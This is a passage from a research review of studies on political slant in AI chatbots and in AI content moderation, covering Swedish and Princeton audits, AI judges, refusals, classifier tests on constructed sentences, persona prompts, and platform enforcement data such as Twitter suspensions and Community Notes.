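No model wrote mostly against any proposal in the neutral version, although the list included leaving the EU, leaving NATO and both raising and lowering taxes. The wording is a likely reason. The paper's example of a neutral prompt is a request for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which invites arguments in favour. The scores therefore partly measure how readily a model supports whatever proposal it is given.

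A tendency to agree can't explain Grok's position on gender. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok scored −0.46 and the other five models averaged 0.83. On repealing the law that governs changes of legal gender, Grok scored 1.92 and the others averaged 0.79. A model that agreed more would have scored higher on both, but Grok took the more conservative side each time. It also showed much more support for making teachers and health workers report undocumented migrants (1.22 compared with −0.03) and for prison sentences for children (1.40 compared with 0.63).

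All six models came closest to the Social Democrats, the main centre-left party, with average distances of 1.45 to 1.52 points. Grok was almost as close to the Moderates, the main centre-right party. But after correction for the number of comparisons, no model was closer to one party than to another by a statistically significant margin.

The study's distance measure also favours parties with mild positions. A balanced text scores 0, while party positions can only be −2, −1, 1 or 2. A model that always wrote balanced texts would be 1 point from a party that always chose "agree" or "disagree", and 2 points from one that always chose "completely agree" or "completely disagree", whatever their politics. The closeness to the Social Democrats may therefore reflect how firmly the party answered as well as what it wants.

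Comparing two models' distances to the same party avoids this problem. Claude was 1.72 points from both the Left Party and the nationalist Sweden Democrats, while Grok was further from the Left Party (1.92) and closer to the Sweden Democrats (1.57). This is stronger evidence that Grok differs from the other chatbots than it is for the claim in the title of Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). As with questionnaire scores, an average near the middle doesn't prove that the individual texts are balanced.

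### ChatGPT with its memory switched on

The models in these audits had no information about the person asking. ChatGPT can use a user's earlier conversations, and Bruinsma told Chalmers University of Technology that studying the effect of this history was a next step. A Princeton team has since measured that effect for the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026).

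The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, a browser extension sent prepared questions through each person's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for. The participants had told the researchers about their politics, but the researchers did not share this with ChatGPT.

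Two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to 3 (favours the Republican side). ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so the researchers measured the average gap between answers with and without memory, then subtracted the gap between two answers in the same setting. After this subtraction, the gap was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party.

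The average effect is small, but it could come from slight changes in many answers or large changes in a few. If roughly one answer in 35 moved three points and the rest did not change, the average would be about the same. In the team's example of such a shift, a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate.

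Only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made an outright recommendation like that. The slant usually came from what an answer emphasised. The team found no substantial differences in tone or in the sources cited.

The results are preliminary. The 160 people had agreed to install an extension that recorded ChatGPT's replies, so they may not be typical users. The comparison may also understate personalisation, because even with memory off, a chatbot can often access a user's full name and approximate location.

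The effect is far smaller than Törnberg and Schimmel found when they told models that the asker was a conservative Republican. Their models had to choose answers to partisan poll questions, while ChatGPT wrote free text and had to infer the user's politics from past conversations, which may have contained few clues. The Princeton audit is the only one of the four that tested a chatbot as people were using it in autumn 2026; the others covered models from 2025 or the first half of 2026.

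### Why the results differ

OpenAI's models had the strongest left-wing slant in the American ratings of May 2025 and in the Post's test, but the company's model wrote the most balanced texts in the Swedish study. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this contrast. The Post allowed 30 words, while the Swedish researchers allowed about 1,000 tokens. In the replication, removing the Post's instructions cut GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers by more than half.

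Whether a text counts as slanted also depends on the country. The Swedish writing tasks came from IssueBench, an earlier project in which, according to Bruinsma and colleagues, all the models leaned towards the Democrats on American issues. They point out that Sweden is generally further left than the United States, for example on taxes and welfare. A text in favour of publicly funded health care is left-wing in the United States but close to the consensus in Sweden. The two projects also used different issues and models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the country.

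Grok's results vary the most. Americans rated it furthest left in late summer 2025, its one-sided answers in the Post's test split almost evenly between left and right, and in the Swedish test it took conservative positions on migration, crime and gender. The first result probably came from a different version, but the Post and the Swedish team both tested Grok 4.3, so the mix of topics is a likely cause of the difference between their results. According to The Decoder, Grok's answer to the Post on transgender rights was also exclusively right-leaning, although it answered many other questions from the left. The average for such a model depends on how many questions the auditor asks about each topic.

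Audits can also seem to conflict because they count different things. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes a test by Forum AI, which asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. The biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini favoured the left, while Grok's mainly favoured the right. The Gemini finding does not contradict the Post's, because it covers only the direction of the biased answers, not their number, and Gemini's two one-sided answers to the Post also leaned left. Forum AI's 90% failure rate on election questions combines factual errors, bias and poor choice of sources, so it does not measure slant.

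### Can an AI judge political slant?

Three of the tests described above used AI judges because paying people to read 148,302 texts would cost too much. But a judge with a political lean might treat its own position as the centre. A left-leaning judge would then rate left-leaning answers as neutral and understate their slant.

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The classifier that Ceron and colleagues first used on training data made the same kind of error. A model with this error would overstate a left-wing slant in chatbots' answers if it were used to rate them. The models Sakhawat's team tested also recognised only 19.2% of far-left content and 2.0% of far-right content.

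AI judges do much better when the question is concrete. In the replication of the Post's test, GPT-5.6 Sol decided whether each short answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both, and matched the Post's labels in 178 of 180 cases. The judges disagreed more on longer answers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with 85% of GPT-5.6 Sol's labels overall, and the two mostly disagreed about answers that mentioned right-leaning ideas but gave them little credence. Two AI judges can also agree because they share a bias, so the author judged 30 answers without seeing their labels, and all 30 matched.

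Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, had people check an AI judge's labels on harder material. They collected 4,600 posts by politicians from ruling and opposition groups in 23 countries, translated them into English where necessary, and had nine models reply to them or share them with a comment. Gemma 3 27B classified each text as supporting or opposing the politician's position. Human annotators found its labels correct for 31 of 35 replies and 28 of 35 comments. With so few cases, its true accuracy could be about 74% to 95% for replies and 64% to 90% for comments.

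It is still easier to recognise support for a stated position than to predict whether the public will see a text as slanted. Hall reports that AI ratings of slant often differ from Americans' ratings, and told Harrison that AI can't yet predict users' perceptions accurately. Human ratings directly measure what users notice, but they don't supply a correct answer either, because Republicans and Democrats gave the same texts different scores and the Post relied on a single reporter.

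How much a judge's bias matters depends on the comparison. In the Princeton audit, each judge rated four answers to the same question together, in random order and without knowing which ones used memory. If a judge rates everything 0.5 points too far towards the Republican side, an answer that should score −1 with memory on gets −0.5, and one that should score 0 with memory off gets 0.5. Both scores are wrong, but the difference is still 1 point, so the estimated effect of memory is unchanged. Comparing answers doesn't remove the bias if a judge detects Democratic slant more readily than Republican slant, because the error then varies with the answer.

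The Swedish study lies somewhere in between. Its judge decided whether a text was for or against a proposal, which takes less political judgment than placing it on a left–right scale. If the judge makes the same errors for every model, the contrast between Grok and the others should hold, but the exact distances between the models and the parties may not. The researchers had prepared 540 texts for two people to check, and this checking was unfinished when they released the paper in September 2026.

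### Refusals

A model can also withhold political information by refusing to answer. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* compares Chinese and other models on 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused substantially more often, and their answers were shorter and less accurate. These gaps shrank on less sensitive questions, so technological or market differences can't fully explain them. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but language mattered less than the model's country of origin.

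One would expect this pattern if Chinese regulation, which requires companies to restrict political content, had shaped the models. The researchers caution that they did not establish this. They observed existing models at one point in time, and a company might also avoid these subjects on its own initiative or train on text that barely covers them. Testing versions of the same models from before and after a change in the rules would provide stronger evidence.

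Refusals were rare in the Swedish study, at 0.9% of all texts. DeepSeek had the highest rate, at 2.9%. It also returned 1,720 blank texts, probably because it reached the length limit before producing a visible answer, rather than because of silent censorship. All but one of the blanks had reached that limit. Counting them as refusals would have raised DeepSeek's rate to almost 10%.

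## Tests of AI moderation on identical posts

A moderation system writes little or nothing, so researchers have to infer any political bias from the posts it flags. Real posts from two parties differ in many ways besides party. The tests in this section therefore keep the text the same or nearly the same. Researchers give the same posts to several systems, change only the group a post attacks, or change only the instructions a system receives.

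### From a post to a score to a decision

Moderation systems usually score posts from 0 to 1, and platforms act on those above a threshold. In a trained classifier, the score estimates how likely human labellers are to call the post harmful. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) points out that platforms turn this graded signal into a yes-or-no action. They must keep or remove a post even when people disagree by degrees about it, as they do with satire or reclaimed slurs.

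Lowering the score threshold for removal catches more harmful posts but also removes more permitted ones. Suppose a platform removes every post that scores above 0.8, and its model wrongly adds 0.1 to the score of every post that criticises one party. The error changes the outcome only for posts that should have scored between 0.7 and 0.8. The harm depends on how many posts fall in that range, which can't be determined from the average shift in score.

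Political bias can enter at every step. Labellers may disagree along party lines about what is hateful. The model may have learned partisan associations in pretraining, as Feng's retrained detectors did. A single threshold may work better for some kinds of posts than for others. When a general language model classifies the posts, the rules in its prompt replace much of the labellers' role.

*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* describes the most capable language models as too slow and expensive to check billions of posts. It tests cheaper models that return only a probability or a choice, at about $0.042 per million input tokens. At that price, checking a billion posts of 50 tokens each would cost about $2,100, not counting the rules sent with each post. But the cheaper models' confidence poorly predicted which comments people disagree about, so a platform that sends only mid-range scores to human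 reviewers could miss many contested posts.

### How raters' politics reach the labels

The best-known evidence on labellers predates the use of chatbots as moderators. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 short posts. Five were anti-Black, five were in African American English, and five contained swearing but insulted no group.

The more conservative the raters were, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts. The correlation was −0.44, which means politics can account for about 19% of the variation in ratings. Scores on a questionnaire about racial attitudes predicted the ratings better (−0.57). Conservatives found the swearing more offensive, but that correlation was weaker (0.17). In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts from existing datasets, and the conservatives among them rated posts in African American English as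 more offensive and more racist.

A system trained on ratings from a more conservative pool of raters would probably flag fewer anti-Black posts but more posts with swearing or dialect.

Datasets usually reduce several ratings to one label, which can exaggerate the differences between liberal and conservative raters. If 80% of liberals and 40% of conservatives would call a post hateful, a majority of three randomly chosen liberals would call it hateful about 90% of the time, and a majority of three randomly chosen conservatives about 35% of the time. The 40-point gap between raters becomes a 54-point gap between labels, and those labels give a model trained on them no information about dissenting ratings.

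Sap and colleagues asked raters for personal reactions and gave no definition of toxicity. Many datasets come with detailed definitions, which should reduce the influence of politics. But Sap and colleagues note that the creators of some hate speech datasets deliberately chose raters with liberal views.

It is less clear how much of this reaches a finished system. Sap and colleagues compared their raters with Perspective, Google's widely used toxicity scorer. On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on the racial attitudes scale, and at 0.17 with the ratings of those who scored low. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers call this comparison a pilot.

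Some datasets now record each rater's politics. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) uses two of them, one with 6,227 texts rated for hate speech and the other with 4,638 rated for toxicity. Developers can use such data to check whether a model's ratings are closer overall to those of one political group. But with only about four to six raters per text, they can't tell what each group thinks of a particular post.

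### Seven systems and 1.34 million sentences

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, built their posts by combining words and phrases. Each hostile sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups and added a phrase such as "are a plague on society". Most then ended with one of 70 additions, which ranged from vague calls to act to calls for extermination. Every combination appeared once, giving 958,500 sentences. (The paper reports 55 hostile phrases, but this total is consistent with 54.) The researchers also wrote about 379,000 positive and neutral sentences.

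They tested seven systems. Two were moderation endpoints from OpenAI and Mistral, which take a text and return scores for categories such as hate. Four were general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3). Newer models have since replaced all four. The seventh was Perspective, which will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

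The average score for the hostile sentences ranged from 0.943 for Mistral's endpoint to 0.514 for Perspective. The range was even wider for attacks on "woke people." The table shows the six systems for which the paper's text also gives a score for attacks on Christians.

| System | "Woke people" | Christians | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral endpoint | 0.943 | 0.970 | 0.027 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 | 0.065 |
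| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 | 0.104 |
| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 | 0.080 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 | 0.124 |
| OpenAI endpoint | 0.417 | 0.814 | 0.397 |

Comparisons down a column are less informative than they look because the systems measure different things. The endpoints' scores represent confidence that a text breaks a rule. The general models rated severity from 1 to 10, with 5 defined as "moderate hate speech", and the researchers apparently rescaled those ratings to run from 0 to 1. Perspective scores toxicity, which is broader than hate. Some of the spread between systems therefore comes from their different units. The last column avoids this problem because it compares each system with itself. All six gave higher scores to attacks on Christians, and OpenAI's endpoint did so by far the most.

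Lower scores also don't necessarily mean fewer flags, because the systems have different thresholds. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the pattern of results that Mistral's endpoint flags anything above 0.629 and OpenAI's anything above about 0.40. If both gave a post 0.5, only OpenAI's would flag it. For the general models, they estimated the score at which a flag became more likely than not. GPT-4o and Claude, which gave fairly low scores for these two groups, also tended to have the lowest thresholds.

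These estimated thresholds varied with the group under attack, which the researchers interpret as a sign of unequal standards. But the models were required to give the flag before the rating, so they could not have worked out a rating and then applied a threshold to it. The estimates therefore describe only how the flags and ratings were related.

Differences in how the models understood the prompt probably don't explain much of the disagreement. The researchers tried ten prompts, some of which included a definition of hate speech, on 1,000 sentences. Each model's answers barely changed, and the models still disagreed with one another.

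### Bias or a correct reading of the rule?

Averaged over all seven systems, attacks based on sexual orientation scored 0.822, race 0.786, gender 0.769 and religion 0.737. Attacks based on class scored 0.576, education or ideology 0.557, and membership in an interest group, such as animal rights activists, 0.500. Fasching and Lelkes describe these differences as unequal protection.

Yet they define hate speech as disparaging people for protected characteristics such as race, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation. Under that definition, "All Ivy League students are evil" is an insult but not hate speech, so a low score is correct. It would be a mistake only under a broader rule, such as a ban on abusing any group. The main prompt for the general models contained no definition, so readers can't tell from the scores which rule a model applied.

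The category averages also mix neutral names with slurs. Judging by the paper's list of groups, five of the eight entries for sexual orientation are slurs, while most for education are plain descriptions such as "graduate students". Slurs tend to raise the scores, so some of the gap between the categories comes from word choice.

Work on other classifiers suggests that systems disagree partly because their rules differ. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) ran three safety classifiers on the same sentences. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.60. Meta's Llama Guard agreed less with them, with kappas of 0.34 and 0.30. Its categories come from Meta's usage policy and give a lot of weight to privacy and intellectual property. Of the sentences that Llama Guard flagged but simpler filters had passed, it put 69% in one of those two categories.

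Applying a rule correctly can still have uneven political effects. A rule that covers religion but not political belief protects evangelicals but not "woke people", although Americans often use both terms to refer to a political camp. Any fault lies with whoever wrote the rule.

A better test of the model itself compares two groups that the rule treats alike, such as Democrats and Republicans. In *Danger in the Machine*, a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, Rozado (2023) ran this test on the moderation system OpenAI used in January 2023. He combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates to make 6,764 insults, and aimed each one at every group. The system scored insults about liberals as more hateful than the same insults about conservatives, and insults about Democrats as more hateful than the same insults about Republicans. A rule about protected characteristics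 can't explain these differences, because it would cover both sides or neither.

The effect was modest. The choice among four party labels accounted for 2.4% of the variation in scores, and the choice among eight ideological labels accounted for 6.6%. The exact wording also mattered, as "left-wing people" scored above "right-wing people", but "right-wing people" scored above "leftists". OpenAI has since released newer moderation models, so the test is mainly useful as a design to repeat. Fasching and Lelkes's average for ideology can't replace this result because it combines groups from across the political spectrum.

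### What constructed sentences leave out

The same words can mean different things depending on the group they describe. "Need to go back to where they came from" is a familiar threat when aimed at immigrants but makes little sense when aimed at graduate students. Many people would accept "All Nazis are evil" as a moral judgment. A system that scores such sentences differently depending on the group may be accurate rather than biased.

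The positive sentences raise the same difficulty. Mistral's endpoint gave scores above 0.99 to praise for members of the Ku Klux Klan, while OpenAI's gave 0.03. The researchers treat the high scores as false positives, but many human moderators would also remove a post that called Klan members great people. Clearer mistakes were rarer. Mistral's endpoint averaged more than 0.1 on praise for Republicans, but it also did so on praise for blind people and white-collar workers, so this wasn't a partisan error.

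Template sentences also lack the sarcasm, quotation and coded language that real systems often misjudge. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services with five million queries based on four datasets. The services relied heavily on group names such as "black", missed coded hate speech, and over-flagged counter-speech, meaning posts that argue against hate. A politically active user who quotes an insult to condemn it would be at particular risk of being flagged.

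The sentences also don't reflect what a platform receives, because each group appears equally often, whereas some groups attract far more abuse than others on a real site. Platforms such as Facebook and X don't disclose which systems they use. In Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Fasching calls it "highly likely" that they use or are considering these or similar ones. Determining whether removals are uneven in practice would require platforms' enforcement records.

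### Political personas and real posts

Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, kept the posts fixed and changed the persona each model was told to adopt. They first had six open models, three text-only and three that also read images, answer the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 fictional personas. For each model, they picked the 100 personas with the most extreme and clear-cut scores in each corner of the compass. The model then adopted each of those 400 personas in turn to classify the posts.

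The text models judged 10,000 posts from the hate speech dataset that Feng and colleagues had used, and the table gives each model's flag rate. The paper does not list flag rates without a persona, so those in the first column are calculated from its accuracy and F1 scores, assuming the run without a persona used the same posts.

| Model | No persona | Right-authoritarian | Left-authoritarian | Right-libertarian | Left-libertarian |
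|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 35% | 28.9% | 30.2% | 30.2% | 31.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | about 32% | 29.1% | 28.2% | 28.3% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | about 36% | 31.5% | 34.7% | 35.2% | 36.7% |

Accuracy hardly changed between personas; for Llama 3.1 70B, it was 78.9% under right-authoritarian personas and 77.9% under left-libertarian ones. But the published precision figures show that the model flagged about 520 more of the 10,000 posts under the left-libertarian personas. By the dataset's labels, about 210 of those extra flags were correct and 310 were wrong, so they nearly cancelled out in the accuracy score.

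How much a persona flagged depended on more than whether it was left or right. In Llama 3.1 70B, right-libertarian personas flagged slightly more than left-authoritarian ones. In Qwen, only the left-libertarian personas stood out, while the other three groups flagged almost the same amount.

The prompt told the model to reflect the persona's likely "values, biases, worldview and sensitivity level to hateful content", which could exaggerate the differences between personas. But many of the "extreme" personas were not openly political, so more partisan ones might have produced larger gaps. The left-libertarian examples include a socialist campaigner, but also a sports fan who doesn't follow college basketball.

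Personas from the same corner agreed with each other slightly more than with those from other corners. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average kappa was 0.88 within a corner and 0.84 between corners. When the posts attacked political groups, agreement fell to 0.58 within a camp and 0.41 between camps.

Those political posts were 688 Reddit comments, all of which human labellers had marked as abusive. For this test, the researchers used the 200 personas furthest to the economic left and the 200 furthest to the right. They summarised the gap as an odds ratio. If left-wing personas flag 69.6% of attacks on liberals, their odds are 69.6 to 30.4, or 2.29. The right-wing personas' odds are 51.0 to 49.0, or 1.04, which makes the ratio about 2.2. A ratio below 1 means that the right-wing personas flagged more. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

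| Group attacked | Left personas flagged | Right personas flagged | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wingers | 61.2% | 41.4% | 2.23 |
| Liberals | 69.6% | 51.0% | 2.19 |
| Democrats | 64.9% | 49.0% | 1.93 |
| Communists | 68.8% | 55.0% | 1.78 |
| Conservatives | 53.9% | 61.6% | 0.73 |
| Republicans | 55.5% | 68.0% | 0.59 |
| Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% | 0.54 |

Left-wing and right-wing personas were each more likely to flag attacks on their own side. Qwen 2.5 32B showed the same pattern, but Llama 3.1 8B, the smaller Llama model, did not. Its left-wing personas flagged more attacks on every group than its right-wing personas did, including attacks on right-wingers (56.6% versus 42.5%). Civelli and colleagues suggest that larger models reproduce partisan loyalties more fully. The results fit that explanation, but they come from three models in two families.

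The University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026) describes this finding as models being harsher on "criticism" of their own side. But every post in the test was labeled abusive, so the test included no ordinary criticism, and a persona that flagged everything would have had a perfect score. The results show which abuse the personas on each side missed, but not whether they would flag legitimate criticism of their own party.

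### What a persona reveals about a model without one

A persona prompt shows what a model can do on request, but it is weak evidence of what the model does when nobody asks it to take a side. Llama 3.1 8B flagged more posts without a persona than with one from any of the four camps, and adding a persona changed its behaviour more than the persona's politics did. Llama 3.1 70B flagged about 36% of posts without a persona, a rate between those of the two libertarian camps. The 8B result is a reason for caution in linking that rate to the left-libertarian scores that many models get on questionnaires.

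Testing a model without a persona on the 688 political posts would help show whether it has a partisan default, but Civelli and colleagues' table for those posts covers only the personas. The left-wing personas flagged 70% of attacks on liberals and 55% of attacks on Republicans. The same result from a model without a persona would suggest a partisan default, as long as the two sets of posts were equally abusive. Debevc and colleagues found that political roles had modest effects, but this doesn't settle the question either, because none of the ten groups in their test was political.

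Personas can also improve a model's score for reasons that have little to do with politics. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) tested newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS, on posts that people had labelled normal, offensive or hateful. Agreement was lowest among the political personas, and a right-wing persona matched the labels much better than a left-wing one in GPT-OSS and a Mistral model. But the models generally rated posts more harshly than the labellers had. A persona that makes a model more lenient would correct part of that error, even if its political judgment were no better.

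### Newer models with written rules

Platforms that use general language models are more likely to give them a policy than a persona. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave recent models the written moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network, and asked them to cite the rules behind each decision. The models usually reached the same decision. When Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5 agreed on a post, they cited similar rules, with a correlation of 0.87 between how often the two models cited each rule. When they disagreed, the correlation fell to 0.48. Many of the disagreements were therefore about which rule applied, as well as how strictly to apply it. Human judges didn't consistently prefer one model's decisions.

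*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) breaks moderation into separate criteria. On ordinary harmful-or-not benchmarks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the strongest and most consistent of the models tested. Agreement on the labels was lower for a criterion that depends on the author's attitude and whether they endorse what the post expresses. Moderating political posts often requires judging this, because people quote their opponents to attack them.

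## Enforcement records from social media platforms

On a real platform, unlike in a laboratory test, one political side may break the rules more often than the other. The number of removals from each side therefore depends on both users' behaviour and the platform's enforcement.

### Why removal totals don't measure bias

Suppose sides A and B each publish 1,000 posts, and 100 of A's and 40 of B's break the rules. A detector catches 90% of the rule-breaking posts and wrongly flags 2% of the permitted posts from either side, and the platform removes everything the detector flags. The last column shows the results if the detector wrongly flags 6% of B's permitted posts but still only 2% of A's.

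| | A | B | B, with 6% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking posts removed | 90 of 100 | 36 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Permitted posts removed | 18 of 900 | about 19 of 960 | about 58 of 960 |
| Total removed | 108 | about 55 | about 94 |
| Share of removals that were correct | 83% | 65% | 38% |

The even-handed detector removes almost twice as many of A's posts as B's. The biased detector removes B's permitted posts at three times the rate of A's, yet its totals, 108 posts for A and about 94 for B, look much fairer. If its false positive rate for B were 7.5%, the totals would be exactly equal.

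Each of these comparisons has a name in research on algorithmic fairness. Demographic parity means removing the same share of each side's posts. Equalised odds means catching the same share of each side's violations and wrongly removing the same share of each side's permitted posts. Predictive parity means that a removed post is equally likely to have broken the rules whichever side it came from. The even-handed detector satisfies only equalised odds. Its removals from B are less often correct because B has fewer violations and more permitted posts that could be removed by mistake. When two sides break the rules at different rates, a detector that wrongly removes any posts can't satisfy both equalised odds and predictive parity.

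To judge a platform by equalised odds, a researcher needs to know which posts broke the rules and which posts the platform removed. Field studies have mostly had to estimate how users on each political side behave, without seeing the platform's errors.

### Suspensions after the 2020 election

*Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) summarises a study that Mosleh and four co-authors published in *Nature*. They identified 100,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020, then randomly sampled 4,500 who had used #Trump2020 and 4,500 who had used #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

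The researchers also looked at the news sites each group had linked to before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers and a politically balanced panel of 970 Americans rated 60 sites for trustworthiness, according to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* By the panel's ratings, the median Trump supporter in the sample had shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median Biden supporter. Seven other datasets, covering 2016 to 2023 and 16 countries, showed a similar association between conservatism and sharing low-quality news.

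If links to low-quality sites are a fair guide to rule-breaking, the Trump group resembles side A, and a neutral platform would have suspended more of the group's members. But the study doesn't estimate Twitter's false positive rate for either group. The similar ratios, about four to one for links and 4.4 to one for suspensions, can't replace such an estimate, because the researchers didn't know which rule each suspended account had broken.

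*Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes how Twitter removed 70,000 accounts on 8 January 2021, after the violence at the US Capitol. This happened during the study period, so some of the Trump group may have lost their accounts for reasons unrelated to the news they shared. Mosleh and the co-authors accept that their analysis can't rule out bias by the platform. They claim only that unequal suspensions are not, by themselves, evidence of it.

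### Who decides what counts as misinformation?

Calculating error rates assumes agreement about which posts break the rules. Suppose A's supporters accept that 55 of their 100 flagrant posts are violations but regard the other 45 as legitimate opinion. The detector removes about 40 of those 45, so by their count it has removed 58 or 59 of A's 945 permitted posts. A's supporters can then cite a false positive rate of 6.2%, about three times B's 2%, even though the detector has not changed.

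The most serious objection to the suspension study is that journalists and fact-checkers may lean left, and that their idea of misinformation may reflect this. The researchers used the politically balanced panel to address that objection. They also repeated the analysis with ratings from only the panel's Republican members, and the Trump group had still shared far more low-quality links. The panel did not simply mark down conservative outlets, since its higher-rated sites included the New York Post and the Daily Mail as well as the New York Times. Its lowest-rated sites included Before It's News and Real News Right Now.

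The answer is convincing for sites but less so for individual posts. An accurate article on a distrusted site counts as low quality, and a false claim with no link isn't counted. People may also give a site a low rating because they have never heard of it. The period studied matters too. Reason points out that Trump supporters had an obvious motive to share claims of a stolen election in 2020, and suggests that Democrats were more likely to share dubious excuses for Hillary Clinton's defeat after 2016. The researchers agree that the pattern could differ at other times.

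### Which party's posts get Community Notes

X's Community Notes program allows a study of posts instead of websites, and takes the verdict away from professionals. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. In simplified form, its "bridging" algorithm predicts each rating as

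predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous the rater is, and f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, which the algorithm infers from past ratings. If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for the approval. The remaining term, i_n, is high only when a note gets more approval than shared viewpoint predicts, and X uses it to decide whether to show the note.

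In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) examined 218,382 notes that volunteers proposed on English-language posts between January 2023 and June 2024. They inferred each poster's party from the accounts the person followed and, where needed, from a language model's reading of recent tweets. About 60% of the proposed notes were on posts by Republicans. Raters approved 10.4% of these, compared with 6.8% of the notes on Democrats' posts. Republicans therefore had 13,658 displayed notes and Democrats 5,911, which gives the study's headline ratio of 2.3 to 1. The paper calls these totals posts, but they add up to its number of helpful notes, and a post can have more than one. Using only one of the two follower-based methods lowers the ratio to 1.7 or 2.1, depending on the method.

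To check whether the imbalance arose because X has more Republicans, Renault and colleagues sampled 474,394 posts containing the word "the". They found that Democrats still posted more, although the Republican share had grown since Elon Musk bought the company. The imbalance also grew from 1.5 to 1 among proposed notes to 2.3 to 1 among displayed notes, which need support from both sides. The researchers argue that it should have shrunk if the cause were that most volunteers are Democrats.

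This is good evidence against the simplest charge, that a left-wing majority votes conservatives down, but it doesn't rule out subtler asymmetries. If Republican raters were more willing than Democratic raters to approve corrections of their own side, notes on Republicans would pass more often even if they were no more accurate. The reverse is just as possible, and the study doesn't test for either.

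Volunteers also choose what to check. *Request a Note* (2025) covers 98,685 posts that users had asked volunteers to examine. Users requested notes more often on Democrats' posts, while volunteers wrote them more often on Republicans'. The volunteers favoured more misleading posts, so their choices may have been reasonable, but the count omits any misleading post that nobody picked.

The pool of raters is also narrower than the word "community" suggests. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) found that about 20% of raters supply 80% of the ratings, and that the most active raters are more politically polarised than the rest. Rerunning X's published algorithm without small numbers of these raters noticeably changed which notes appeared. The ratio of 2.3 to 1 measures what X displayed and is weaker evidence of how much misinformation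 each party posts, though it agrees in direction with the suspension study.

### Users who ask Grok

Volunteers wrote the notes in that study, but language models now do much of the fact-checking on X. Since March 2025, users have been able to tag Grok under a post and get a public answer, often to the question "is this true?" *@Grok Is This True?*, by the same three researchers as the Community Notes comparison, examines 1,671,841 English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity, a rival chatbot, between February and September 2025.

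Users who asked Grok for fact-checks were more often Republicans, and those who asked Perplexity were more often Democrats. Users from both parties were more likely to query posts by Republicans, and both chatbots were more likely to rate Republicans' posts inaccurate. These ratings agree with the volunteers' verdicts but aren't independent proof, because users chose the posts and the two models may share a political lean.

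The chatbots also often disagreed with each other. They gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts both had rated, and on 13.6% one rated the post true and the other false. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's public account agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64% of the time. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), a later version of the study with 188 posts, reports 57.9% for Grok and 59.3% for the humans. Because professional fact-checkers disagree with one another this often, a model's disagreement with one of them is poor evidence that the model is biased.

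Grok can perform particularly badly on breaking news. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts and found that Grok was inconsistent and struggled to authenticate AI-generated media.

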